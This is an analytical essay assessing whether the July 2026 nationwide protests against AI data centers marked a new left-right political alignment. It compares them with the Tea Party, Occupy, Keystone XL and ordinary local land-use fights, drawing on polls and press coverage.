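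In July 2013 Georgia's utility regulators, all Republicans, required Georgia Power to add a large amount of solar capacity. The activists had pressed for this before they formally announced the coalition. Later that year the utility dropped a proposed fee on customers with rooftop panels, and in 2015 the state made it easier for homeowners to finance them. Dooley took the same approach to Florida. The coalition seems to have faded. Its members had already worked together in 2012, when Tea Party activists and the Sierra Club both fought a transportation tax in the Atlanta area.

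The Georgia alliance weakens Kremer's explanation of why Humans First split. She said that left and right have different vocabularies, but that was also true in Georgia. There, the Tea Party activists and the Sierra Club kept their own organizations and supporters, and agreed only on what they wanted from one utility. Humans First tried to put both sides in one group with a broad program on AI. Kremer may be right that such a group couldn't last, but a narrower agreement on NDAs or electricity rates might have.

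### Scale, sponsor, language and durability

| Case | Scale | Sponsor | Main language | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | At least 1,022 rallies, 440,000–810,000 people | National conservative groups, then local chapters | Freedom from government | Protests nearly over by 2014 |
| Occupy, 2011 | 951 cities worldwide, including planned protests | Experienced activists, without formal leaders | The 99% against the 1% | Two months in the park; some networks lasted |
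| Kelo, 2005 | Changes to the law in 45 states | A libertarian law firm, with support from civil rights groups | Property | The opinion lasted; no joint organization |
| Keystone XL | The pipeline's route and Washington | Landowners, tribes and environmental groups | Land and water | Years, with some ties moving to new pipelines |
| Green Tea Coalition, 2013 | One state | Tea Party activists and the Sierra Club | Choice for one side, clean power for the other | A few years |
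| July 18 protests, 2026 | 142 rallies by the organizer's count, probably a few thousand people | Humans First and local groups | A say for communities | Too early to tell |

The campaigns against Keystone XL and Georgia Power won specific decisions with far smaller crowds than the Tea Party's, because a president or a few regulators could grant their demands. Opponents of data centers are in a similar position, since a county board can stop a project. It is less clear whether they can stay together. In June 2026, *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) reported that some experts wondered how long the issue could avoid the usual partisanship. Three months later, *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) still described a debate that cut across the parties.

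## Was The New Republic right that the protests only looked typical?

The New Republic was partly right. It was unusual for a right-wing group to call a national protest against private construction, and opponents of data centers were winning unusually often. But the protesters' complaints and demands were much like those in other fights over large buildings, and The New Republic based its hopes for a new left-right politics on one rally in New Jersey.

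### Heffernan's argument

The New Republic published Virginia Heffernan's article on July 23, five days after the protests. Heffernan thought the protests were new because a right-wing nonprofit had called them, not "the usual tired hippies," and because she couldn't sort the crowd in Kenilworth by party. In her account, residents protested because CoreWeave and local politicians had excluded them from a decision about their town. She saw them as refusing the company its "social license to operate," an industry term for public acceptance that she equates with the consent of the governed. She concludes that the day, in the subtitle's words, "portends a potential sea change in American politics."

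Heffernan's observations are well supported, since two other reporters described much the same crowd, but her inferences are weaker. She writes that "the whole town of Kenilworth" seemed to understand that CoreWeave had pushed it out of the democratic process, but nobody polled the town, and many opponents lived outside it. She says the company had "seized their land," although she reports earlier that it had bought most of a former corporate campus. She calls the politicians "compliant or corrupt" without offering evidence of corruption.

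Heffernan goes furthest beyond her evidence near the end, where she finds "brotherly solidarity" at "any one of the 142 protests across 42 states" though she describes only one. Even there, the remark about Muslims by Wilkes, the Trump supporter, fits poorly with her description of the movement as pluralistic, though she deserves credit for printing it.

Heffernan also seems to get a number wrong. She writes that the day was aimed at 120 construction projects in 37 states, including 18 in Texas. Texas had exactly 18 protests in the final count, and KSL's *Data center protests go national as backlash grows*, an early version of the Reuters story, gave at least 125 protest locations, so 120 was almost certainly an earlier count of protests. Opponents were fighting about 1,500 projects, according to Teirstein and Yoder, and the rally in Spring Hill, Florida, had no immediate project to fight.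 The error doesn't damage her argument, but it wrongly makes the day sound like a campaign against particular sites.

Heffernan was also on the protesters' side before she got to Kenilworth. In an earlier column for The New Republic, she called opponents of data centers "ordinary Americans" of a type "we need more of in politics," and compared them to Huckleberry Finn and Homer Simpson. Her open sympathy doesn't make her reporting wrong, but it may explain why she concluded so much from one friendly moment between two people in the rain.

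### Populists against technocrats

Gaby Del Valle of The Verge also thinks the old party lines don't fit, and she sees a divide between populists and technocrats that might replace them. At a conference the year before, she had found people from the center-left to the center-right in favor of nuclear power and AI and debating how to build them well. The populists of both parties distrusted the whole project.

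If populists are the ones objecting, as her reading suggests, opposition should be strongest toward the two ends of the political spectrum and weakest in the middle. Heffernan's reading doesn't predict this. Teirstein and Yoder cite survey data that fit the pattern, with 53% of conservative Republicans opposing a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate ones. Liberal Democrats were also more opposed than moderate ones in Pew's surveys. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's program on climate change communication, told Teirstein and Yoder he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were.

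CNBC's October poll doesn't fit, because Trump's MAGA supporters, who should be the most populist Republicans, were more favorable to data centers than Republicans as a whole. This may be because Trump had spent part of the autumn arguing with them. According to Axios, he warned on August 31, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." If he persuaded them, their loyalty to him still mattered more than any new divide.

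Asked before Florida's August primary what it would mean if Byron Donalds, Trump's candidate for governor, lost over data centers, Del Valle also said it would be "a massive signal." Donalds won with 48.7% of the vote and Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins came second with 24.8%, according to Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds set for November faceoff with Democrat David Jolly* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the voters therefore chose one of two candidates she had described as pro-data center. This is only weak evidence against her, since she had said an upset would surprise everyone in the state. The race also wasn't a vote solely on James Fishback's proposed ban, because his campaign called for suspending aid to Israel and for a "sin" tax on OnlyFans, a site known for pornography, according to The Daily Wire's *Byron Donalds cruises to victory in fight to succeed DeSantis*.

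### Could conservatives capture the anger?

Kat Tenbarge of Spitfire News attended the same rally as Heffernan and left worried. Tenbarge largely opposes generative AI and distrusts the right, and she thinks the movement could help conservatives who are looking for "a new populist identity" after Trump's second term. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone in Kenilworth admiring Humans First, because the national group gets press coverage and contacts from protests driven by local groups' anger. Steidler mentions emails and texts inviting people to the protests, so Humans First evidently had a way to contact people again.

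Another article in The New Republic, published the day before the protests, raised the same possibility, asking whether "someone" was "playing someone," but treated it as harmless. If the left was in control, conservatives might end up supporting green policies, and if the right was, socialists would have to accept some religious allies. The article concluded that "the only losers are the oligarchs." Tenbarge would presumably reply that a movement's leaders bring their other aims with them. She thought the group's talk of child safety was the kind that often hides hostility to gay and transgender people.

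In elections, however, the left had benefited more from the anger than the right had. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan, hadn't planned to talk about data centers, but voters kept raising them, and he beat two more moderate Democrats in his primary. WNYC quotes him as saying that four had been proposed in the district since he declared his candidacy. In Wisconsin, Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, used a moratorium to build support for her campaign for governor. These candidates had other issues too, and Democrats did well almost everywhere in November. Conservatives would probably find it easier to lead the cause once Trump, who defends data centers, no longer leads them.

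### A left-wing cause in conservative packaging

Berrien, in the conservative Daily Wire, argued in June that Humans First was really left-wing. He cited its staff and software, which mostly show where the group came from, and its focus on water, energy and noise. Those issues, he wrote, have historically moved environmentalists more than Republican voters. *How the Left Convinced Americans That AI Data Centers Are the Root*, in the also conservative National Review, makes a broader version of this argument, saying that the left spread weak environmental claims. Steidler, whose think tank favors data centers, thought the crowd in Charles Town, West Virginia, confirmed that the group wasn't conservative.

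The point about issues has some merit. When the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked people to explain their views in their own words, opponents in both parties used "water" and "power" most. Democrats used "environment" much more often than Republicans did. But the left raising a concern first doesn't make it a left-wing concern, because people with wells have an obvious reason to care about groundwater whichever party they vote for.

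Wilkes's case also counts against Berrien's argument. She had never heard of Humans First, so she could not have been misled by its conservative label.

But Wilkes is nearly as much of a problem for Heffernan, whose argument starts from Humans First's politics. If Wilkes and Faber, the anti-Trump protester, both came because of CoreWeave, then the group didn't create their agreement, and its right-wing politics do very little to explain why the crowd was mixed. Heffernan can't easily use Wilkes's ignorance to dismiss the astroturf charge and then treat the sponsor as a reason to think the Kenilworth rally was new. She could reply that the sponsor is evidence of a change among conservative organizers, not among residents. That seems right, but that change is much smaller than the one she predicts.

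### An alliance built on mistaken fears

The conservative Washington Examiner's *The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies* takes a less flattering view of the agreement, arguing that if "the far Left and the populist Right" choose the same villain within months of each other, people should ask whether both got there by independent analysis. In *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers*, published in the Examiner the day before the protests, Rosen (2026) had acknowledged that the unease extended to rural residents of red states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the most careful version of the argument. It grants that data centers "raise some real challenges" but holds that most objections "collapse under scrutiny" and that the real problems come mainly from government policy.

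Some of the fears are false. A person in Florida told Del Valle that all cattle born near data centers are stillborn. Del Valle traced the story to one farmer in Texas who said he had lost one calf.

The fear about electricity bills is harder to dismiss. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service report that found little evidence, as of the end of 2024, that data centers were affecting rates nationwide. But the report also found that data centers had helped lower costs in North Dakota and were partly responsible for higher prices in the mid-Atlantic. New Jersey is in the mid-Atlantic, so the Kenilworth protesters had grounds to worry about their bills.

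Correcting every error would also not answer the complaint about exclusion. The writer Jasmine Sun told Thompson (2026), in *Why Americans Hate Data Centers*, that people in San Francisco, where she lives, tend to picture an opponent as someone who has watched too many TikTok videos. She then visited four sites in Michigan and Wisconsin, where residents asked how their mayor could have signed an NDA and almost never brought up job losses or deepfakes.

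In *No data centers in my backyard*, Sun also reports hearing "I don't believe them" in response to every assurance, whether about closed-loop cooling, tax payments or jobs. She attributes this distrust to the secrecy. Borrowing from the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, she argues that people want recognition of their worth as well as material benefits, and that a backroom deal signals that their consent never mattered. The Examiner could instead take the distrust as proof that evidence can't persuade opponents, and both explanations probably apply to some people. Sun's explanation supports Heffernan's point about democracy better than anything in Heffernan's own article, because it draws on several towns and comes from someone who admits she started out believing the caricature.

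### An ordinary fight over a large building

Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centers, attributes the backlash to "garden-variety" NIMBY feeling (from "not in my backyard") and a general fear of technology. Heatmap News' *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* had made the comparison in September 2025, noting that opponents' arguments about prime farmland and a way of life were familiar from fights over solar and wind farms. In Howell, Michigan, without needing a national group to set a date, so many people came to object to one proposal that the town moved the hearing to a high school gym.

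The protests also resemble earlier ones. Zweifel-Keegan's *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* describes a pattern that has repeated across the country. Residents discover a project late, start a Facebook group, pack the zoning hearings and demand a moratorium. If officials refuse, the residents search public records and turn to lawsuits, recalls or ballot measures. Kenilworth followed much of this pattern. Minnesota farmers who fought a high-voltage power line in the 1970s followed a rougher version of it. They decided that special interests had captured their county and utility commissions, and some, calling themselves "bolt weevils," shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled towers.

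*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an August post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the opposition to data centers must be opposition to building anything, because power lines poll about as badly as coal plants despite having "approximately zero downsides." People with transmission towers on their land would dispute that premise, but the comparison still shows that a project can be very unpopular without involving AI.

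The NIMBY reading has trouble explaining the scale of the protests. Reason concedes that big-box stores and hog farms are ugly too, and that nobody has started a nationwide revolt against them. It suggests that people accept that houses and shops must go somewhere but don't accept this about data centers. Sun similarly argues that data centers have almost no advocates, while nuclear power and public housing do have them, especially among people who live far away from them.

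Distance is also a problem for the NIMBY reading, because only 8% of opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, cites Pew's estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, so many opponents probably live near a data center without realizing it. But a data center they haven't noticed can't be what bothers them, and Pew found that living near one makes little difference to people's views.

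Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that for people with no data center in their backyard, "What they oppose is AI." Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) likewise calls the land-use fights a proxy for anxiety about AI. In February, Yglesias (2026) thought instead that skeptics were worried about local impacts (*I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*). These accounts may describe different people. The residents Sun interviewed had a project to fight, and they talked about their council. Someone with no project nearby who tells a pollster that data centers are bad has less to go on beyond their opinion of AI and the companies behind it.

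Money doesn't seem to settle every objection, which suggests that local costs aren't the whole problem. The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Sun found that in real towns larger offers sometimes made people more suspicious, so the survey probably overstates how easily money could win support.

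### Typical of what?

Heffernan's remark about hippies suggests that "typical" meant typical of a progressive street protest. The July 18 protests were odd by that standard, but much less odd for a local fight over land.

The evidence about the **sponsor** supports Heffernan. A Tea Party veteran who sits on the Republican National Committee doesn't normally organize protests against companies for building things. If Berrien's account of the group's origins were entirely right, the sponsor would be even less typical. In Kenilworth, though, a coalition of local residents led the rally, as one would expect in a zoning dispute.

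The evidence about the **crowd** supports neither Heffernan nor her critics. She generalized from Kenilworth and Steidler from Charles Town, and the few other rallies that reporters described don't settle which was closer to normal. Fortune (2026) reported that conservative farmers and the state Sierra Club took the same side against labor leaders in a packed firehouse in Murdock, Nebraska. *Everybody Hates Data Centers* (Messersmith-Glavin, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine In These Times, similarly describes anarchists and "disgruntled Trumpists" side by side. These accounts show that Kenilworth wasn't the only event with a mixed crowd, but they are too few to support a generalization to "any one of the 142."

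The **language** was ordinary, which supports Reason and Heatmap. "Hey hey, ho ho, data centers have got to go" would work against almost any building with the name changed. Humans First's talk of patriots was more distinctive, but none of the reporters in Kenilworth recorded a protester using it. Heffernan was right that residents felt robbed of a democratic decision, but the Minnesota farmers had felt the same about a power line.

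The protesters also made ordinary demands to stop a particular building, replace the council, and ban the next one. Heffernan admired their focus and thought it would protect them from infighting. She is probably right, but they were focused because a land-use fight has a specific goal. Wilkes and Faber could both oppose CoreWeave without agreeing about anything else, but left and right disagreed once the question became whether to stop construction statewide.

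The **results** are the best evidence for Heffernan, although few of them came from the July 18 protests. Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures and got governors of both parties to change course, which is unusual for neighbors, who more often stop a single project. Local opposition also led to 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, twice the previous record, but that was less than 1% of the 2,788 projects then in development. Reason points out that cancellations have grown partly because proposals have. And opponents lost some of the biggest fights. In Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners approved the 40,000-acre project over the objections of hundreds of people, and one commissioner explained that "everybody has property rights."

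A sea change would require the politics of the parties to change, and opponents had so far changed only the politics of data centers. Washington Examiner's *AI data centers spur anger across the political spectrum* warned in November 2025 that issues that don't naturally belong to the left or right soon become partisan, and gave COVID-19 as an example. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder, "This feels to me like the early days of the fracking fight." He had campaigned in New York against fracking, a method of extracting natural gas, and many Republicans there were angry about it at first. After New York banned fracking in 2014, he expected other states to follow. Instead, the gas industry and Republican officials recast opposition to fracking as an environmentalist plot against workers, and only five states have a ban today.

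Trump's August attack on towns reluctant to accept data centers was a similar attempt, but several prominent Republicans, including the governor of Texas, took the opposite position. It was an election year, and opposition to data centers was rising in the polls.
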